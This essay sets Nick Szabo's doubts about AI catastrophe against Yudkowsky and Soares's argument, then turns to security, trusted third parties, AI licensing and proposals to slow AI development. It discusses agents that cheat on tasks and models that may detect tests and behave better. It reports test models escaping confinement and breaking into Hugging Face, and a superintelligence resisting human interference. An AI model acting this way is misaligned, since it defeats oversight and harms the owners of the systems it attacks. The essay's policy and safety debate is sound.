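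By 2025 Yudkowsky's estimate was very high. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that using anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every mental task, would probably end in catastrophe. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line, and they can't read its goals from its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from the ones the developers wanted. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, and it would be clever enough to succeed. Developers couldn't learn from this failure as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

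Szabo's complaint about tiny probabilities does not apply to this argument, so he would have to dispute its steps. He would probably accept that the machines are hard to understand, since he wrote in 2011 that people struggle to decipher what software produces. He would dispute that one machine could win. In the LessWrong thread he predicted that the first general AI would be "extremely inferior" to existing algorithms at any particular task, and that by then machines would have replaced people in nearly every job except those where customers want human company. The first general AI would therefore face machines that were better than it at every task.

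Another commenter asked what would happen if general AI came early, before anyone had invented the specialised algorithms to replace people in much of their work. Szabo answered only that the evidence favoured his view. Events have since come closer to the commenter's scenario, because language models are general in the sense that people are, and they arrived when people still did most jobs. Szabo's main reason for favouring the low probabilities is therefore weaker than it was in 2012, though the high ones may still be wrong.

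His better argument is that the effects of software "occur a little at a time", so people can deal with each problem as it appears. This could also be true of general models. Companies release them in a series, each somewhat more capable than the last, and users discover their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that methods that work on a system too weak to defeat its makers may fail on the first one that is strong enough. Much depends on how similar those two systems are, and on whether people use the time between them well.

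### What can be tested

Szabo's charge that nobody can falsify claims about general AI was reasonable in 2011, when there were no such systems to examine. Researchers can now test parts of the argument, for example by giving AI agents tasks with clear rules and counting how often the agents cheat.

Such a count would help test one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. That part would gain support if agents kept cheating however developers trained them, and lose some if cheating became rarer as models became more capable.

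Whether cheating could lead to extinction remains an open question. An agent may cheat on a task only to get a good score, and its cheating does not show that it could take control of anything. A low rate of cheating is not conclusive either, because a capable model might detect the test and behave better than usual. Optimists and pessimists can accept the same test results without changing their estimates of doom, unless they say beforehand which results would change their minds.

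No experiment can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would kill the people running it. This fits Szabo's complaint about claims that nobody can check until it is too late to act. But nobody can safely check the opposite claim either, that a superintelligence built with current methods would be harmless, and the companies trying to build one rely on a similar assumption. When Szabo assigned the burden of proof in 2011, a small charity was asking for donations. Now the companies ask everyone to accept a risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask everyone to give up whatever benefits a superintelligence might bring. Szabo's rule about people who ask for money does not settle which side has to prove its case.

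## Computer security, ownership and central control of AI

Szabo thought that computers could become dangerous. Under his 2011 post, a commenter called Michael asked whether somebody would eventually build a general machine that surpassed people, and whether it would pose a massive risk. Szabo answered that specialised software would beat such a machine in war as well as in the market, so all the important threats would come from specialised software. He was thinking mainly of malware, which attackers use to take over other people's computers. He advised anyone who wanted to study the risks of computers to start with the harm computers had already done.

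### Living on the income from machines

In the same comments, Emile feared that machines would replace people, as engines had replaced horses, once they could do the work more cheaply. Szabo replied that horses owned nothing, so their owners could feed most of them to dogs when engines replaced them, whereas people would own the machines. He imagined an economy in which everyone could live like a trust-fund heir, on dividends and capital gains from companies whose machines did the work. People without shares would entertain the shareholders or polish their nails until they had saved enough to buy some. In his October 2025 post about gold, he assumes a similar abundance.

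Saving enough could take a long time. Suppose shares return 4 per cent a year after inflation. An income of $40,000 then requires $1 million in shares, and someone who invests $10,000 a year reaches that sum after about 41 years:

$10,000 × (1.04^41 − 1) / 0.04 ≈ $1 million.

Abundance might shorten the wait by raising returns or making goods cheaper, but wages might fall as everybody competed for the few remaining jobs. Szabo did not discuss who would own the shares at the start, although that determines how many people could live this way.

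Szabo himself pointed out another weakness, his assumption that "ownership still works", meaning that people would still control their machines. He called this assumption the "wild card". Some owners had already lost control of their computers through poor security, and he called this the real issue. He thought questions about the goals of a general AI were too vague or too anthropomorphic to be useful.

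### What cryptography can protect

Szabo's hopes for security came from cryptography. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. It can be built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Szabo argued that if people could defend computers against malware as well as symmetric encryption defends a message, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has".

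The arithmetic supports him. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. A quantum computer would need roughly the square root of the number of keys in steps, which at the same speed would still take about ten trillion years. If the attacker becomes a thousand times faster, the defender can cancel the gain by adding ten bits to the key. A cleverer attacker might find a shortcut through a particular cipher, but a true one-way function has no practical shortcut.

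Attackers usually look for a flaw in the software around the cipher, steal the key, or trick its owner into handing it over, rather than try every key. Szabo described these limits in his February 2017 essay *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*. Data encrypted in transit usually ends up unencrypted on a computer whose administrator can read or change anything. The more strangers send someone email, the more likely that person is to receive a fraudulent message or malware. Bitcoin's transaction record had suffered almost no losses in eight years, yet thieves had robbed exchanges and other services built around it. The attacker's intelligence matters greatly in attacks like these, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at deceiving people.

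Events in 2026 cast doubt on Szabo's forecast that the important threats would all come from specialised software. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). This was the loss of control that Szabo had worried about, but general models caused it. He had told Gwern that specialised malware would break security "vastly more effectively" than a general machine, and long before one existed. Criminals have used specialised malware for decades. But Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a general language model, has exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Neither case shows how a general model compares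 with the best dedicated tool, so specialised software may still be better at particular attacks, but it is clearly no longer the only serious threat.

ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that some researchers thought it too anthropomorphic to say that OpenAI's system had gone "rogue", since it was working towards a goal that people had set. Szabo would probably agree with them. The owner of a computer needs protection from the intrusion whether or not "rogue" is the right word.

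Szabo also mentioned researchers he knew who believed that people could make computers safe from viruses. One approach is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. Testing covers only a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input within stated limits. Even a 32-byte input has 2^256 possible values, too many to test. The proofs take a lot of expert work. Engineers spent about 20 person-years on seL4, the core of an operating system.

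Language models might lower that cost by writing the proofs. Users would not have to trust the model, because a separate program can check each step, but they would have to trust that program and make sure the proof establishes the property they need. A proof about software also would not stop an employee from giving away a password. Still, seL4 supports Szabo's view that people can make some software secure against even a very clever attacker, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes.

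### The case against trusted third parties

A trusted third party is a person or institution whose honesty and competence a transaction or system depends on. In *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo argued that engineers add one to a design when they cannot solve a security problem, and then treat the problem as solved. He endorsed a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which makes the weakness obvious.

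His main example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of a website or person so that others can communicate with them securely. Szabo had led a team that built one. Verisign, the most popular authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software itself cost a user only a few dollars. Software becomes cheaper to run as computers improve, but a company that checks identities has to keep paying people. A website needed a certificate to offer secure connections, so the authority also decided which websites could offer them. In the 2017 essay Szabo warned that such authorities can become "singular points of political control and failure".

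His alternative is trust minimisation, which means designing a system so that its users depend as little as possible on trusted third parties. Sometimes mathematics can replace the third party altogether. More often a designer divides the job among several parties, so that one dishonest party cannot do much harm. A mix, a design by the cryptographer David Chaum, passes a message through a chain of relays to hide who sent it. One honest relay is enough to protect the sender's privacy. If there are three relays and each has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that all three are dishonest is

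0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

But the message gets through only if every relay works. If each works 95 per cent of the time, only about 86 per cent of attempts succeed, and the sender has to retry the rest. Bitcoin makes a similar trade-off on a larger scale. Szabo estimated in 2017 that its mining computers used more than 500 megawatts of electricity, and he thought this was worthwhile because many computers checking one another could replace a single trusted institution.

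In the 2001 essay, Szabo also argues that personal property should not depend on third parties. A car key works without the manufacturer's permission, and the pioneers of personal computing wanted owners to have the same control over their machines. A shareholder, by contrast, relies on directors to run the company honestly, a registrar to record who owns what, and courts to enforce the claim. Szabo's picture of people living on dividends therefore depends on many of the institutions he described as costly and fallible, even if the machines are perfectly secure.

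Szabo did not want to abolish trusted third parties. He wrote that the economy depends on established ones such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. He was more suspicious of new ones, because they cost a lot to build and nobody knows how well they will last.

### Licences and an agreed slowdown

Szabo is not known to have applied these arguments to AI regulation, so what follows is inference. A body that licenses AI models would be a new trusted third party. It would decide who could release a model, and everyone else would depend on its judgement and honesty. An agreed slowdown would need someone to check that participants kept to it.

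The United States created something close to a licensing body in 2026. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to let the government examine their most capable new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. The law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order explicitly bars officials from making this review a mandatory licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The think tank Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a company cannot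 treat such a request as voluntary after watching the government punish a rival.

Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the website Lawfare in October. The administration still had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. The August analysis describes how a president could abuse this power, for example by giving one political party early access to a model, or by holding back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but secrecy makes these abuses hard to detect. Szabo's objection to certificate authorities applies well to this system, because a single gatekeeper decides who may take part.

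It fits less well with a law that has published rules and a right of appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict dangerous models temporarily, if it discloses its reasons and courts can review them. Szabo might find this easier to accept. The references in his essay *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* include two of James Madison's Federalist papers on the separation of powers, and Conner's proposal divides authority similarly.

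In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. According to ABC News, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

- Leading AI companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to monitor their safety practices.
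- The US government might waive antitrust rules so that companies could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies elsewhere did not speed up while American companies slowed down.

Anthropic planned to admit evaluators in any case, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same.

Each part makes one party vulnerable to another. The public would depend on evaluators who work inside the company they are judging. A company that slowed down would fall behind if its rivals secretly carried on. Szabo's 2001 essay discusses a partial remedy called remote attestation, in which special hardware lets a distant user confirm what code a server is running. A similar method might let companies or governments confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. They would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and the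 method would miss any unreported data centre.

Dave Karpf also objected to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2001 Szabo had described the wish to be the third party everyone relies on as "a power trip that's hard to refuse". However, Amodei does not ask for companies to set the pace alone, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed principles for AI legislation.

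### Why distrust of central control does not settle the matter

Szabo's essays don't firmly support the conclusion that he would oppose both licensing and a slowdown. In 2017 he counted law among the institutions that reduce people's vulnerability to violence, theft and fraud. He also dismissed utopian schemes and thought it usually better to adapt long-evolved institutions than to design new ones. He might therefore prefer liability law and courts to a new agency, though both approaches can restrict what AI companies do.

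Leaving AI companies unregulated would not remove central control either, because most people use language models on servers that belong to a few companies. Szabo wrote in 2017 that users of web services are "fully vulnerable" to whoever has access to the server. In January 2026, Amodei named AI companies, his own industry, as a source of risk. They control large data centres and the most advanced models, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A licensing body might abuse its power over these companies, but without one the public has to rely more on the companies' restraint.

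Downloading a model and running it at home avoids the companies' servers and is closer to Szabo's idea of personal property. But the owner cannot tell from the weights what the model has learned to do, and owning a copy does not protect them from a stranger who uses another copy to attack them.

Szabo's method for choosing a security design also leaves open whether AI needs a regulator. He advised engineers to leave a small security hole unplugged if the attack was not a serious threat in practice, because bringing in a third party would not be worthwhile. His example was SSH, a program for secure remote access. It does not require a certificate authority to vouch for the other computer on first contact, and he knew of no case in which an attacker had exploited this gap to violate a user's privacy. The same advice favours doing without a regulator if general AI is as harmless as he believed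 in 2011, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody could follow it and reach the opposite conclusion.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares Szabo's preference for decentralisation but takes the danger from superintelligence much more seriously. He set out his position in the essay "My techno-optimism" in late 2023 and later discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he worried that unscrupulous politicians might gain control of AI, and noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million people with a staff of 500. He also called the science-fiction world in which superintelligent machines obey human beings "an incredibly unstable balance". Dividing control of AI among many people would address his worry about politicians, but it would not make a superintelligence obey any of them.

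In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin described how governments might slow AI down if liability law proved too weak, without giving one authority the power to favor particular companies. Large AI computers would keep running only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same permission would apply to every machine, so the signatories could not shut down one company and spare another. Like Chaum's mix, the design gives up some reliability to protect against abuse, because any one of the three bodies could stop all the machines by refusing to sign.
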